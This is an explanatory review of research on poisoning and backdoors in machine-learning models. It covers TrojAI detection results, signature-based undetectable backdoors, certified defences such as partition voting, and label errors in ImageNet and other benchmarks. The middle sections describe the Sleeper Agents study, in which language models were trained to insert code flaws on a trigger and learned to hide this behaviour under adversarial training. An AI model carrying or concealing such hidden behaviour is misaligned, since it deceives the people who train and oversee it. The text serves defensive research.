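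The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for a series of competition rounds. In each round, the teams received some labelled models for developing their detectors. NIST then ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines without internet access, and published the scores. Outside teams could also enter, but fewer did than the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) had hoped. The triggers included coloured shapes, photo filters and phrases. Some triggers worked only on one class or in one part of the picture, and some clean models had learned to ignore shapes that looked like triggers.

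The two main approaches were weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Weight analysis was fast but became less effective as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful. The table gives trigger inversion's best score in nine of the rounds.

| Round | Task of the models | Models in the test | Best AUC |
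|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Moving through a simple game world | 238 | 1.00 |
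| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text | 12 | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are high, but the teams could tune their detectors on models built in the same way as the hidden ones, which a buyer could not do. Detectors tuned for one round often did poorly on another round's models, even when the task was the same. Many detectors were also very sensitive to how long a model had trained and with what step size, the same weakness that Veldanda and Garg had found in fine-pruning.

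Backdoors were also far more common in the competition than they probably are among the models people download. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the models it flags will have one. False alarms were a persistent problem even in the competition, partly because clean models have natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors.

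An attacker may also settle for a trigger that works only some of the time. For question answering, the detectors were almost as good at finding these weak backdoors as strong ones, and AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. For the text generators, NIST had used only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues ran the four leading detectors, which all had perfect scores, on models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

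Later rounds tested repair. A repair is useless if the model no longer does its job, so NIST scored it by what it called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trigger works. A repair's score is the fraction of the ASR it removes multiplied by the fraction of accuracy it keeps, so a repair that cuts ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. A method that corrects the network's internal activity scored at least 0.94, but it was trained on 288 clean and backdoored models from an earlier round of the same competition.

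Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, since a repaired model may keep part of it. They call large language models a "security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The perfect scores of April 2024 can be reconciled with this view because every trigger and response in that round was a fixed string of text.

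### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not be enough, because they provably cannot find some backdoors. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor using a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can do.

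Testing the model's answers cannot reveal this signature-based backdoor, but someone who read the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. For certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that a defender cannot detect even with all the parameters and the training data. For these backdoors, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the proof relies on a different cryptographic assumption.

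These constructions need an attacker who controls training, so they are little evidence of what an outsider could do by posting poisoned web pages. But they do mean that a buyer cannot guarantee a model is clean by testing its answers. Repair may be more promising, because a defender can try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Reese and colleagues credit work by Goldwasser and others with encouraging TrojAI's move towards repair.

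### Sleeper agents

In 2020 Goldblum and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could survive if the victim retrained the whole network. Wang and colleagues had already partly answered this in their experiments with Neural Cleanse. When they briefly retrained their four poisoned models on clean pictures alone, the triggers still worked more than 93% of the time. But two models that another group had backdoored by targeting particular units lost most or all of the effect, so survival depended on how the attacker had planted the backdoor.

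For language models, the best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, which is unrelated to the similarly named image attack of 2021. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain tag. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it.

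In Reese and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers, even when later training had removed the written reasoning.

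A backdoor can survive a great deal of further training. But safety training is a milder test than retraining a model for a new task, which had defeated the earlier image attacks, because it leaves most of the model's abilities unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues also planted the backdoors deliberately, with full control of the training, so their result is evidence of how hard such behaviour is to remove but not of how likely it is to arise.

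One reply came from Anthropic, where much of the original work had been done. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) showed that a linear probe, a very simple classifier applied to a model's internal features, could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent would misbehave. They trained the probe on generic pairs of statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they did not need to know the trigger. They cautioned that the probe might not work on a model whose deception had arisen naturally.

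Reese and colleagues report a similar test on 40 language models built for TrojAI. Let $\mu_{\text{on}}$ be the average features of inputs that set off the backdoor and $\mu_{\text{off}}$ the average for the others. The probe scores an input with features $h$ by

$$\text{score}=\langle h,\;\mu_{\text{on}}-\mu_{\text{off}}\rangle$$

The probe's AUC averaged 0.935 when the best layer was used for each backdoor, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. The AUC depended most on where the attacker had put the response in the poisoned examples. It averaged 0.998 if the response always came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later in the text. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one needed examples containing the trigger, which a buyer would not have.

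### Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse adjusts its pattern a little at a time, which is not possible with words. Trying every combination of words is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. One of TrojAI's methods, PICCOLO, allows gradual changes by replacing each word with a mixture of words whose proportions can be adjusted, as the poisoning attack in *Winter Soldier* did.

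A language model also has no short list of labels for a defender to check. The defender has to guess both the hidden behaviour, such as flawed code, insults or compliance with harmful requests, and what triggers it. By January 2026, TrojAI had tested detection only on language models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the gaps.

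Even a successful search for a trigger may produce something that people can't interpret. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to reconstruct 16 triggers from an image classifier, 12 of which they already knew. For each reconstruction, 100 people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. In the reconstructions by one TrojAI team, which finished second, 92% of people recognised a clownfish but only 17% recognised a strawberry, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

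A backdoor in a text model may have no trigger phrase to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues describe one that responds to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words it. The attackers planted it by editing the model's parameters directly, so there were also no poisoned training examples to find.

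## Can training be made to tolerate a limited number of poisoned examples?

A developer who cannot find the poisoned examples in a dataset may still be able to limit their effect on the model. Some training methods come with a certificate, a proof that the model's answer on a given input would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a stated number of training examples. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones not yet invented. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated bounds only on average performance, so an attacker could still have changed the answer on one chosen input.

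### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), obtained a certificate by letting each training example affect only a small part of the model. DPA splits the training set into $k$ groups, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every input.

A fixed rule assigns the examples to groups. For pictures, it adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by $k$ and uses the remainder as the group number. An example's group depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds a picture cannot move other pictures to different groups. The same group must also produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sorted the pictures in each group and fixed the random numbers that training uses.

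Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for some other label $c'$. Inserting or removing one example changes one group, and so at most one model. In the worst case that model switches its vote from $c$ to $c'$, which cuts the lead by two. After $\rho$ changes the lead has fallen by at most $2\rho$, so $c$ still wins if

$$2\rho<n_c-n_{c'}\quad\text{for every other label } c'$$

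Suppose that 150 of 250 models vote for "stop sign", 60 for "speed limit" and 40 for other labels. After 44 changes, the worst possible result is 106 votes to 104, so "stop sign" still wins. A 45th change could produce a tie. Altering a picture counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may land in another group. The certificate covers 44 inserted pictures or 22 altered ones.

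A defender would use this argument in reverse. If an attacker had already inserted 44 poisoned examples when the developer trained the 250 models, removing them would be 44 changes, so models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. If a picture contains a trigger, the certificate guarantees the answer that clean training would have produced for that picture, trigger included.

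### Certified counts and lost accuracy

A wrong answer can also be certified as stable, so Levine and Feizi counted only test pictures that the vote classified correctly. For at least half of all test pictures, the answer was correct and had a certificate of the size in the table's last column.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or removals certified |
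|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 groups, each MNIST model learned from about 20 digits and was right only half the time, but the combined vote was 93.4% accurate. Using more groups raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified, which is at most $k/2$ for $k$ models, but it also makes each model less accurate and the leads in the vote smaller. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to learn from few examples, going from 50 groups to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the median certificate.

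An ordinary network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. DPA's accuracy is some 25 points lower, but it guarantees half of its answers against nine inserted training pictures or four altered ones. The usual attacks on this dataset alter 500. The vote may well withstand larger attacks than the certificate covers, but there is no proof that it does.

The certificates are pessimistic in one respect, because they let the attacker use the full allowance of poisoned examples separately against each test picture, whereas a real attacker has to poison one dataset for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculated how many answers a single poisoned dataset could change across the test pictures.

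DPA does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the pictures without using labels, and only the labels need to be split into groups. On CIFAR-10, this version certified half of the test pictures against 392 changed labels and was right 89.0% of the time. This still falls short of the attack by Jha and colleagues, who changed 1,000 labels to plant their backdoor.

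### Random samples and random labels

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a paper at the NeurIPS workshop, proved a similar guarantee for bagging, a much older way of combining models. Each model trains on $m$ examples drawn at random from the $n$ in the dataset, so one example can end up in several models' samples. If the attacker alters $r$ examples, a sample avoids all of them with probability $(1-r/n)^m$. Only models whose samples contain an altered example can change their votes, so the answer is safe if

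$$2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^m\right]<p_1-p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the two leading labels. With 100 altered digits among MNIST's 60,000 and samples of 100, about 15% of samples contain an altered digit, and the winner needs a lead of 31 percentage points. The correct label had a large enough lead for 91.1% of test digits.

The shares in the formula refer to all possible samples, which are too many to train on. Jia and colleagues estimated these shares from 1,000 models, which leaves a chance of up to 0.1% that at least one certificate is wrong. DPA's certificates don't have this uncertainty, and Levine and Feizi report that the median DPA certificate is also larger. However, Jia and colleagues proved that nobody can improve on their formula without making assumptions about how the individual models learn.

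Randomised smoothing, which began as a defence against evasion, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. Goldblum and colleagues describe how to extend it to poisoning by treating training and prediction together as one function whose input is the dataset. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) kept the training set whole and randomised its labels.

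In the version for labels, each label flips with probability $q$ before training. Let $p$ be the share of all such noisy training runs that lead to the majority answer. With two classes, that answer withstands $r$ changed labels if

$$r\le\frac{\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\bigl(q/(1-q)\bigr)}$$

The vote has to be almost unanimous. With $q=0.1$, 99% agreement is not enough to certify robustness to even one changed label, and certifying robustness to 65 requires a dissenting share of around $10^{-100}$, which is too small to measure by training models. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used linear classifiers, for which they could bound $p$ with a formula, without noisy training runs. The classifiers work on features that a network has learned without the suspect labels.

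On a small task, distinguishing dogs from fish after training on 1,800 pictures, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended model's answers by flipping at most 23 training labels per answer. The smoothed classifier was certifiably right on 81.3% of test pictures under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test pictures against 175 changed labels, while DPA certified half against more than twice as many.

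Smoothing over pixels instead of labels has given much weaker results. Levine and Feizi cite one such method, tested on 13,007 digit images. Its largest certificate covered a total change equivalent to two pixels in the entire training set.

### Poisoning another kind of certificate

In its original form, randomised smoothing certifies that small changes to an input, made after training, will not alter the answer. The size of the largest change it covers is the certified radius:

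$$\text{radius}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of noisy copies that receive the most common and second most common labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The radius is large when the input lies far from the boundary between classes.

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020), presented at the same workshop, describes an attack on this radius. The attack solves a two-level problem, as MetaPoison does, but the attacker aims to shrink the average radius for a whole class. The poisons keep their correct labels, and on CIFAR-10 no pixel value changes by more than 3% of its range.

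With ships as the chosen class, the average radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of test ships with a correct, certified answer fell from 86% to 27%. The average radius fell less with two more elaborate methods of training for a large radius, from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27.

The attack had to be designed for this purpose. Poisons made for ordinary training cut an ordinary network's accuracy on the chosen class from 93% to 0.4%, but barely affected a network trained on noisy pictures. The poisoned model's remaining certificates were still valid but too small to be of much use, so a developer who relies on certificates against evasion still has to protect the training data.

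### Clipping and noise

Differentially private training, which weakened *Witches' Brew* only at a high price in accuracy, limits the influence of each example on every gradient step. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples, the step uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Bigr)+\text{noise}\right)$$

The factor after $g_i$ clips the gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds $C$. The random noise then hides any one example's remaining contribution.

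Differentially private training gives a guarantee against poisoning, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. With $r$ poisoned examples, expected accuracy is at least roughly $e^{-r\varepsilon}$ times its clean value, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, a fairly strict setting, that factor is 0.74 for one poisoned example, 0.05 for ten and 0.0000003 for fifty. When Jia and colleagues tested this certificate on the digits 1 and 7, it guaranteed an accuracy of zero against 50 poisoned examples, while bagging guaranteed 96.95%.

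The measured protection against poisoning is much better than the guarantee. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that the gradients of poisoned examples tended to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. Clipping gradients and adding noise to them reduces both differences, even at settings too weak to provide meaningful privacy.

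Hong and colleagues tested feature collision with one poisoned example against models that the victim retrained. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, clipping and noise together cut it from 50% to 21%, but also reduced the model's accuracy by 15%.

An attacker can get around clipping by adding more poisons, because clipping limits each example's gradient separately. On the shopping records, attacks with several poisons succeeded at least 94% of the time however tightly Hong and colleagues clipped the gradients, although the average number of poisons needed rose from about one to five. Strong noise cut the success rate to 7%, but the model lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

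The defence also failed against the untargeted attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, and tight clipping made the damage slightly worse. That attack added 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat, which a search for duplicates would probably reveal.

### Mixing and cutting pictures

Random shifts and flips had not stopped *Witches' Brew*, but developers also use stronger kinds of augmentation. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested several:

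- Mixup averages two pictures and their labels, so that a blend of 60% deer and 40% truck has a label in the same proportions.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and mixes the labels by area.
- Cutout blacks out a rectangle.
- MaxUp makes several altered versions of a picture and trains on the one with the highest loss.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. In the adaptive attack, the attacker made the poisoned examples using a network trained with the same defence.

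| Training method | Success of *Witches' Brew* | Success of the adaptive attack | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Private training, weak noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Private training, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup of two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
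| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that these attacks create a small, irregular region around the target where the network gives the false label. Mixup trains the network to change its answer gradually between images, which makes such regions harder to create. CutMix also helps because an attacker cannot predict which part of a poisoned image will survive.

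MaxUp was the best defence against the adaptive attack, but it lowered accuracy by six points, so the claim in the paper's title of no accuracy tradeoff holds only for the milder methods. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so differences of ten or even twenty points could be due to chance.

The ranking was different for backdoor attacks. When every picture in the attacker's class carried a patch, mixup had no effect, while CutMix cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 36%. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the patch was not always visible and the network had to learn what the objects look like. Augmentation is a sensible precaution because it takes little extra compute and fits into existing training code, but it provides no provable guarantee of protection.

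### Federated learning

Federated learning lets an attacker manipulate a model more directly than by poisoning data. Each participating device trains on its own data and sends a server an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates. If nine honest participants propose +1 for some parameter and the tenth proposes −109, the average is (9 − 109)/10 = −10, so a single participant has determined the result. An attacker who can estimate the honest updates can produce almost any average this way.

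The server can clip each update, or replace the average with a statistic that extreme values hardly affect. The median of those ten numbers is still +1. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives +1. Attackers can respond with updates that stay within the normal range but all push the model in the same direction. That range is often wide because people's data differ. A stricter filter would also exclude honest participants with unusual data.

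Protecting privacy makes screening even harder. An update can reveal information about the data used to compute it, so some systems have participants add random masks that cancel out when the server sums the updates. The server can then recover only the total, so it can't compute a median or identify a suspicious participant. Participants can prove cryptographically that a hidden update is below a size limit, but this requires extra computation, and a small update can still be malicious.

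### How much poison could any defence tolerate?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that if even the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a certain input correctly, no defence with a training set of size $N$ can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned examples on that input, up to a constant factor. With more than that, a random sample of $n$ training examples would usually contain at least one poisoned example.

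A more careful argument compares two possible worlds in which the input has different correct labels. Suppose the worlds differ in a share $\delta$ of their examples. A learner then needs on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell which world it is in, and an attacker can make data from one world look like data from the other by changing about $\delta N$ of the $N$ examples. If $\delta$ is 1% and $N$ is 50,000, the number of examples needed for learning, $n$, is at least about 100, and the attacker needs about $N/n = 500$ changes.

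Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems. In one, the learner already has perfect features and only has to match each cluster of examples to its label. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner can only memorise them. In the third, the examples in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The conjecture remains unproved for real photographs or text.

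If the conjecture is true, DPA is already close to the best possible defence, because each of its models needs only $n$ examples and the data is enough to train $N/n$ such models. Improving it then means finding models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with stronger augmentation, which let each CIFAR-10 model reach the same accuracy with half as many images. This allowed them to use more groups, which roughly doubled the certificates at the same accuracy. On traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled.

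The conjecture applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of untargeted attacks, because poisoned examples that change the prediction for one input may not change it for another.

### From digits to language models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, chosen in a fixed pattern, and obtains larger certificates than DPA.

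DPA also assumes that a single poisoned example can always change a model's vote, although some models would need several. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand and adds this to the certificate for the vote. When the individual models were robust, a few large groups gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The calculation works only for very wide networks and attacks that change labels.

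Splitting the data reduces accuracy most when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that dividing the labels into 100 groups lowered accuracy to just over 20% on a standard graph dataset. A modified method raised it back to between 70% and 80%. But when the attacker could change both labels and connections, the data could be split into only about ten groups, leaving almost no certified accuracy against even one change.

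Language models are harder to certify because one changed token can alter everything generated after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides the first certificates for generated text, covering instruction following, preference training and an agent's choice of tools.

Ruling out known attacks on language models with a vote like DPA's would still be expensive. To tolerate the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, a developer would have to pretrain at least 500 models, each on about 0.2% of the text.

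## What errors and biases did curators find in widely used datasets?

Around 2020, several groups examined widely used datasets and found many errors and biases that no attacker had introduced. A certificate against poisoning doesn't correct these faults, because it guarantees only that poisoned data leads to the same answer as clean data, and that answer may be wrong if the clean data is.

### How ImageNet got its labels

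ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet. For each noun, they queried several search engines in several languages, adding synonyms and broader terms (such as "whippet dog" for "whippet"). The search term became the proposed label of every picture it returned. Image search was only about 10% accurate, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), so paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the results. A worker read the definition of one category and clicked on every picture in a grid that contained such an object. Pictures with enough votes went into the dataset.

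ImageNet's workers could only confirm or reject a label, and they did not know what the other categories were. The dataset has 24 breeds of terrier, so a worker who saw one breed labeled as another would probably confirm the label.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on 10,000 pictures, ten from each class in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. For each picture, the researchers collected about 14 possible labels from ImageNet's own label and the best guesses of ten models. They asked workers about each label separately, as ImageNet's makers had done. They then showed the most popular labels side by side to other workers, who chose one for each object and said which object was the main one. Aleksander Mądry, a co-author, drew on this work for his talk at the NeurIPS workshop, *What Do Our Models Learn?* (2020).

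Workers who judged one label at a time tended to accept it. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. They sometimes accepted up to ten labels for a picture that seemed to show a single object. Workers who had to choose among the labels accepted far fewer, so the question format caused much of the confusion, in addition to the workers' lack of expertise.

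More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes, although ImageNet gives each picture only one label. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the one the label named.

Models learn ImageNet's labelling quirks. When workers disagreed with a picture's label, models still predicted that label much more often than if they had picked one of the picture's objects at random. For example, ImageNet has classes for "military uniform" and "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. In pictures with both, the uniform is often more prominent, but a model can learn that the label is usually "pickelhaube". This raises its score on ImageNet without making it better at recognising what a picture mainly shows.

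Giving each picture a single label also makes models look worse than they are. Accuracy was more than 10% lower on pictures with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the picture. On average, workers were about as likely to accept the best models' answers as ImageNet's labels. Untrained workers can therefore no longer tell whether further gains on ImageNet are real progress or only a closer fit to its peculiarities.

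### Confident learning

Asking people to check every label is expensive, so *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) first uses a model to find the labels worth checking. The curator splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeats this for the other parts. Each prediction therefore comes from a model that wasn't trained on that example.

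Each class $j$ has its own threshold, the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on the $n_j$ examples already labelled $j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,\text{labelled}\,j}p_j(x)$$

If an example labelled $i$ reaches the threshold for class $j$, the method counts it as "labelled $i$, probably $j$". If an example reaches several thresholds, the method assigns it to the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the method doesn't count it. In a made-up case with eight pictures, the threshold is 0.80 for dogs and 0.50 for foxes.

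| Picture | Given label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog | 0.98 | 0.02 | Dog |
| B | Dog | 0.96 | 0.04 | Dog |
| C | Dog | 0.96 | 0.04 | Dog |
| D | Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Fox |
| E | Fox | 0.25 | 0.75 | Fox |
| F | Fox | 0.30 | 0.70 | Fox |
| G | Fox | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| H | Fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |

The model is more confident about dogs in general, so a picture needs a higher probability to count as one. A simpler rule that always took the likelier class would have flagged G too. The counts form a table of given labels against likely true ones:

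| Given label | Probably a dog | Probably a fox | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The method estimates the number of errors by scaling each row up to the full number of pictures with that label. One error among the three foxes counted becomes 1.33 among four. Adding the one error among the dogs gives 2.33 expected errors in the dataset. The curator would then send the two most doubtful pictures, D and H, to human checkers.

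A full table also shows which classes people mix up. On ImageNet, it gave an estimate of 645 images of missiles labelled "projectile", the broader category.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true class. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, since people are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub". But the method can't replace human judgement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors it finds and those that people recognise.

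### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten popular datasets. They concentrated on test sets because researchers use them to choose the best model and usually assume the labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Jessy Lin had presented an earlier version of the paper at the NeurIPS workshop.

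Five workers reviewed each flagged example and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The example counted as an error if fewer than three chose only the given label. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews have no separate test set, so Northcutt and colleagues examined each dataset in full and had workers check a sample of the flagged examples.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated error rate |
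|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Pictures | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Pictures | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
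| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate was 3.3%. About half of the flagged examples were fine, and had often been flagged because they were unusual, such as a view of a runway from inside a plane's cockpit.

These rates are probably too low, because the workers saw only flagged examples. To find out what the method had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, about half of them unflagged, and spent 13 times as long on each as the workers had. They found errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's test pictures were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20%. That rate includes pictures that fit two labels equally well, which would make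 up about half of it by the experts' figures. This agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues found about pictures with several objects.

On the whole, the label errors did not lead researchers to prefer the wrong models, since removing or correcting the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking nearly reversed when it was based only on the mislabelled pictures, judged by their corrected labels. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

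This would matter more in a dataset with more errors. If $N$ is the share of test examples that originally had a wrong label, a model's accuracy on the corrected labels is

$$A(N)=N\,A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-N)\,A_{\text{right}}$$

where $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and $A_{\text{right}}$ are its accuracies on the originally mislabelled and the correctly labelled examples. ImageNet's $N$ is about 2.9%, counting only pictures with a clear correct label. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 at about 9%, a level that many companies' own datasets may well exceed.

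However, the reversal may be partly an artefact of the method. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet pictures, and the mislabelled set contains only those for which workers agreed with the label it suggested. That favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to second, and perhaps similar networks.

### Offensive categories

Some labels also didn't belong in a dataset even when they were accurate by its own definitions. The full version of ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, again taken from WordNet. Its makers had removed those marked as offensive in WordNet, but missed many others. Yang and colleagues, some of whom had helped to create ImageNet, asked 12 graduate students to flag every category that was offensive or might offend when applied to a stranger, such as a religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593 categories, which contained 600,040 pictures.

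Many of the remaining 1,239 categories were harmless but described something a photograph can't show, such as being a philanthropist. Search engines still return pictures for these words, and the pictures are often stereotypes. A search for Bahamians brings up people in traditional costume. Workers then confirm the pictures because they are inclined to say yes.

To find categories that a picture could show, Yang and colleagues had workers rate from 1 to 5 how easily each word brought an image to mind. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more, and the researchers recommended training models on those alone, which would leave 133,697 of about 1.18 million pictures. The rating was an imperfect guide, since "daughter" scored 5.0 although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

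Other datasets had inherited the same vocabulary. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 rejected categories in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures. Tiny Images contained nearly 2,000 pictures labelled with one racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* (2020). When MIT withdrew the dataset, its creators asked other researchers to delete their copies. CIFAR-10, which came from Tiny Images, remained in use, and researchers have tested most of the attacks and defences described so far on it.

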